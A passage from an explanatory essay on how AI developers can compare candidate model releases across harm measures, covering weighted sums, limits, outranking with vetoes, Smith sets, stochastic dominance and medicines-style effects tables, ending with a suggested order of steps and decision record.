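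After the veto, C still outranks A and A still outranks B, but nothing outranks C. This removes the cycle and leaves C alone unbeaten. Neither B nor C outranks the other, so the relation is still not transitive and the ranking is incomplete.

This result depends heavily on which dimension has a veto.

| Veto | Verdict it blocks | Unbeaten |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| Harmful advice, gap of 8 | B over C | C |
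| Cyber requests, gap of 4 points | C over A | A |
| Unauthorised actions, gap of 2 | A over B | B |

A developer could therefore make any of the three releases rank first by choosing which one harm gets a veto. If all three harms had vetoes, no release would outrank another. The veto on harmful advice needs a reason that doesn't depend on these releases, such as evidence that a difference of 8 cases means many more injuries.

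The full method, ELECTRE III, also uses thresholds for small gaps, so that a lead of a tenth of a percentage point need not count as a win. It can rank one option above another, treat them as level, or leave them incomparable. *Multiple criteria decision analysis with the SRF-II method to compare hypotheses* (2020) used ELECTRE III to compare plans for reusing a historic building. It applied many sets of weights, on the grounds that a recommendation from just one of the acceptable sets would be somewhat arbitrary.

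If cyber requests weigh between 0.4 and 0.6, all such weights are equally likely, and the veto on harmful advice stays in place, the simple version leaves C alone unbeaten 50% of the time, A alone 45%, and B and C together the other 5%. This is surprising because weighted sums eliminated C completely over the same range of weights.

### Why the methods disagree

None of these methods contains a mistake in calculation.

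| Method | What remains | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums, cyber requests at 0.4 to 0.6 | A and B | Enough improvement on one dimension can make up for any loss on another |
| Limits of 5% and 2.5 actions | B | Nothing makes up for exceeding a limit, and margins below it don't matter |
| Outranking with a veto on harmful advice | C | The number and weight of the dimensions won matter, but gaps matter only if they are large enough |

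Weights work differently in the first and last rows. In a weighted sum, they set the rate at which one dimension trades off against another, so a bigger improvement counts for more. In outranking, the option that leads on a dimension gets that dimension's full weight, however narrow the lead. With equal weights, C outranks A by two dimensions to one. A weighted sum puts A ahead if cyber requests have a weight of 0.4 or more, because A leads by four percentage points on that dimension.

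A developer should therefore choose a method before seeing the results, based on which method's assumptions fit the harms. A weighted sum is suitable if each additional case of harmful advice is about equally bad and fewer cyberattacks can make up for it. If the developer has good reasons for setting a limit on a harm, it should not use a total that lets improvements elsewhere offset a breach of that limit. Outranking is more suitable when small differences mean little but large ones clearly matter, as with rough severity ratings. When the methods disagree, the choice of release depends on an assumption that the developer needs to defend.

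### Shortlists from a cycle

If the developer uses pairwise majority and finds a cycle, it may still be able to shorten the list. Gordienko and colleagues recommend first checking whether one option beats all the others. If none does, they take the smallest group in which every member beats every option outside it, which social choice theorists call the Smith set. A, B and C form the cycle and all belong to this set, so it doesn't help the developer choose among them. If D is also on the list, the Smith set excludes it because the other three all beat D.

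The Smith set gave a shorter list on 18 of the 19 OpenML datasets where no method beat all the others. Gordienko and colleagues suggest making the final choice by whatever matters most for the application, such as accuracy. For releases, choosing the member of the set with the lowest cyber rate would select A. The cyber rate would then determine the final choice, but only among the options on the shortlist.

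A Smith set can contain a dominated option. Suppose the developer considers A′, A, B and C, where A′ dominates A and therefore beats it. A still belongs to the Smith set because it beats B, which belongs because it beats C, so all four options remain. The developer should remove dominated options before looking for the Smith set.

### Severity levels without exact numbers

Severity ratings cause difficulties for weighted sums because nobody knows the exact size of each step. Stochastic dominance can sometimes compare two options without this information. Suppose that testers grade the harm in 100 conversations with each of three releases:

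| Release | At least mild | At least serious | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| L | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| M | 6 | 4 | 3 |

For every severity level, K has fewer cases at or above that level than L does. Its average harm is therefore lower whatever numbers we give to the levels, as long as worse levels get higher numbers. K and M are harder to compare, because M has fewer harmful cases overall but more severe ones.

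Evaluators can settle this with partial knowledge of how large the steps between harm levels are. Let a be the step from no harm to mild harm, b the step from mild to serious, and c the step from serious to severe. The total harm is 10a + 4b + c for K and 6a + 4b + 3c for M, so K is safer if c is more than twice a. Evaluators who are sure that c is that large can rank K above M without agreeing on exact values for the steps.

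Christoph Jansen, a co-author of *Beyond Arrow*, and his colleagues generalized this idea in *Statistical comparisons of classifiers by generalized stochastic dominance* (2023). Their method uses whatever is known about the order of results and the size of the differences between them. It ranks one option above another only if the first has the better average on every scale that fits this knowledge, and it includes a statistical test for whether the result could be due to chance. The method is attractive for mixed evidence, such as success rates for cyber misuse and severity levels for harm to users, but it can leave options unranked, so the developer may still have several to choose from.

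The partial rankings may also differ from test to test. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) compared the speed and performance of three methods for training neural networks on eight tasks. They ranked one method above another on a task only if the first dominated the second. They then measured how typical each partial ranking was, instead of merging them. The most unusual ranking came from a model trained on *War and Peace*, where the simplest method beat two that were meant to improve on it. An evaluator of releases could look for unusual tests in the same way and find out why their rankings differ from the rest before averaging the results.

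### How medicines regulators set out benefits and risks

Medicines regulators often have to decide about a drug that does better than its alternative on some effects and worse on others. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Regulatory and methodological standards to improve benefit-risk evaluation of medicines* (2014), the agency's expert committee first describes the benefits, risks and uncertainties impartially, and then judges the balance. Separating these steps makes it easier to tell whether two experts disagree about the evidence or about its importance.

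The European Medicines Agency (EMA) summarises the evidence in an effects table. Each row defines one favourable or unfavourable effect and lists its unit, the results for the drug and its comparator, and the strength of the evidence. According to an EMA update, the committee tested the table on nine products in a pilot that began in January 2013.

*Benefit/Risk assessment* (Kouroumalis, 2019) includes part of the table for the cancer drug lenvatinib. Half of the patients who took it went at least 18.3 months before their disease got worse or they died, compared with 3.6 months on a placebo. The table describes this evidence as consistent and significant. The result for survival alone was less certain, and the table includes the reason: some patients switched treatments during the trial, which blurred the comparison. Readers can therefore see that the evidence for the second benefit is weaker.

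An effects table doesn't determine how much each effect should count. A working group of the EMA committee recommended a structured, mainly qualitative approach that explicitly states the importance of each benefit and risk. International guidance, as Kouroumalis summarises it, doesn't favour any particular method and says a descriptive approach is generally appropriate.

There is some evidence that scores are fragile in this field too. *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* (E, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied eight methods to rimonabant, a weight-loss drug that left the European market in 2009 because of psychiatric side effects, including suicide. Small changes to the weights from physicians and regulators reversed the choice between the drug and a placebo. The score based on weights meant to represent laypeople favoured the drug and was fairly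 stable.

This shows that the choice of whom to ask can affect the result. It doesn't show that laypeople would have wanted rimonabant, because statisticians on the research team stood in for them, and the researchers work for Sanofi, which sold the drug. E and colleagues conclude that no single method suits every decision, and recommend combining a descriptive framework with a quantitative one.

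AI developers could use the same table, with one row for each harm or benefit and one column for each deployment option. A column for uncertainty would be especially useful, because a jailbreak test with 100 prompts and one with 10,000 can give the same percentage with different certainty. Developers would also have to state in the table that many AI tests measure only what a model does under artificial conditions, whereas a drug trial usually measures effects on patients.

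### Changing the option

A developer that can't choose between its options, or finds that none passes, can try changing one. Different safeguards or narrower access may be enough, without a new model.

With limits of 5%, 2.5 and 12, B fails only on harmful advice. Suppose the developer offers B only to companies that build coding tools. Fewer people then ask it about health or personal crises, and a new test finds 9 cases of harmful advice per 10,000 conversations. If the other rates stay the same, this option, B′, is within all three limits. It also beats A and C on two dimensions each, so the majority cycle no longer prevents a choice. B′ and C differ by only 4 cases of harmful advice per 10,000 conversations, so the veto no longer applies, and B′ outranks both A and C.

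B′ is still not safer than A for every cyber-request weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Its users also differ from those of A and C, so comparing the rates alone is no longer fair. The developer has to test B′ with requests from its intended users and estimate total harm, because narrower access may not make everything safer. Coding companies, for instance, might send more cyber requests per user. People who lose access also lose the benefits, or may turn to a more dangerous model.

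When neither of two options is safer overall and one involves publishing the model's weights, the developer has a reason to start with narrower access. It can widen access later, but it can't take back copies that people have downloaded. Further training can also remove the safeguards from those copies, sometimes by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends deciding how openly to release a model by how well the developer has demonstrated its safety.

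### An order of steps

The methods work better together than separately, provided that the developer uses them in a sensible order:

1. List the deployment options, including not releasing, and choose the harm dimensions, limits, divisors and range of weights before seeing the results.
2. Put the results in an effects table with their uncertainties, and list benefits separately from harms.
3. Remove every option that fails a limit, and every option that another one dominates.
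4. Compare the remaining options across the range of weights, and remove any that another option beats on every set of weights.
5. Check the remaining pairs for large gaps that a total could hide, using veto thresholds chosen in advance. If some results give only an order, use stochastic dominance or a shortlist instead of inventing exact scores.
6. If nothing passes, or several options remain, try narrower access or stronger safeguards. Test the new option and return to step 3.
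7. If several acceptable options still remain, choose one for a stated reason, such as its usefulness or how easily the developer could withdraw it. If nothing passes, don't release.

The developer has to apply the limits before the weights. Suppose the limits were 7% for cyber requests and 2.5 for unauthorised actions, so that A failed while B and C passed. If the developer had applied the weights first, C would already have been eliminated for losing to A, a release the developer could not use, and B would have been the only option left.

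By contrast, the same options remain whether the developer applies the limits before or after removing dominated options. If an option passes every limit, any option that dominates it passes too.

Step 7 is better than adjusting the weights until one option ranks first, though it may look like a failure of the method. If A and B both pass the limits and each is safer under some reasonable weighting, the developer can choose the more useful one without claiming that it is safer.

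### What the decision record should state

A decision record should let someone who was not there reconstruct the choice and disagree with a particular part. It should include the effects table, the limits, the divisors, the range of weights and any vetoes, with the date the developer set each one. If the developer changed any of these after seeing the results, the record should explain why.

The record should give the developer's reason for rejecting each option: it failed a limit, another option dominated it, or another was safer on every admissible weighting. For each pair that remained unranked, the record should distinguish missing evidence from disagreement about values. More research is needed if the developer doesn't know how often these requests lead to attacks, but if people could not agree whether unauthorised actions should get more than a third of the weight, someone with the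 authority to decide must do so.

The record also has to state who may use the release and what would make the developer restrict or withdraw it. It should list the earlier releases the developer could still offer, so that a series of later choices doesn't end with a release that one of those dominates. For B′, the conclusion might read: "We are releasing this model only to companies that build coding tools. It passed all three limits. A fulfilled cyber requests less often but took too many unauthorised actions, and C fulfilled too many cyber requests. We do not claim that this release is safer than A under every reasonable weighting, and we will test it again before offering it to the public."
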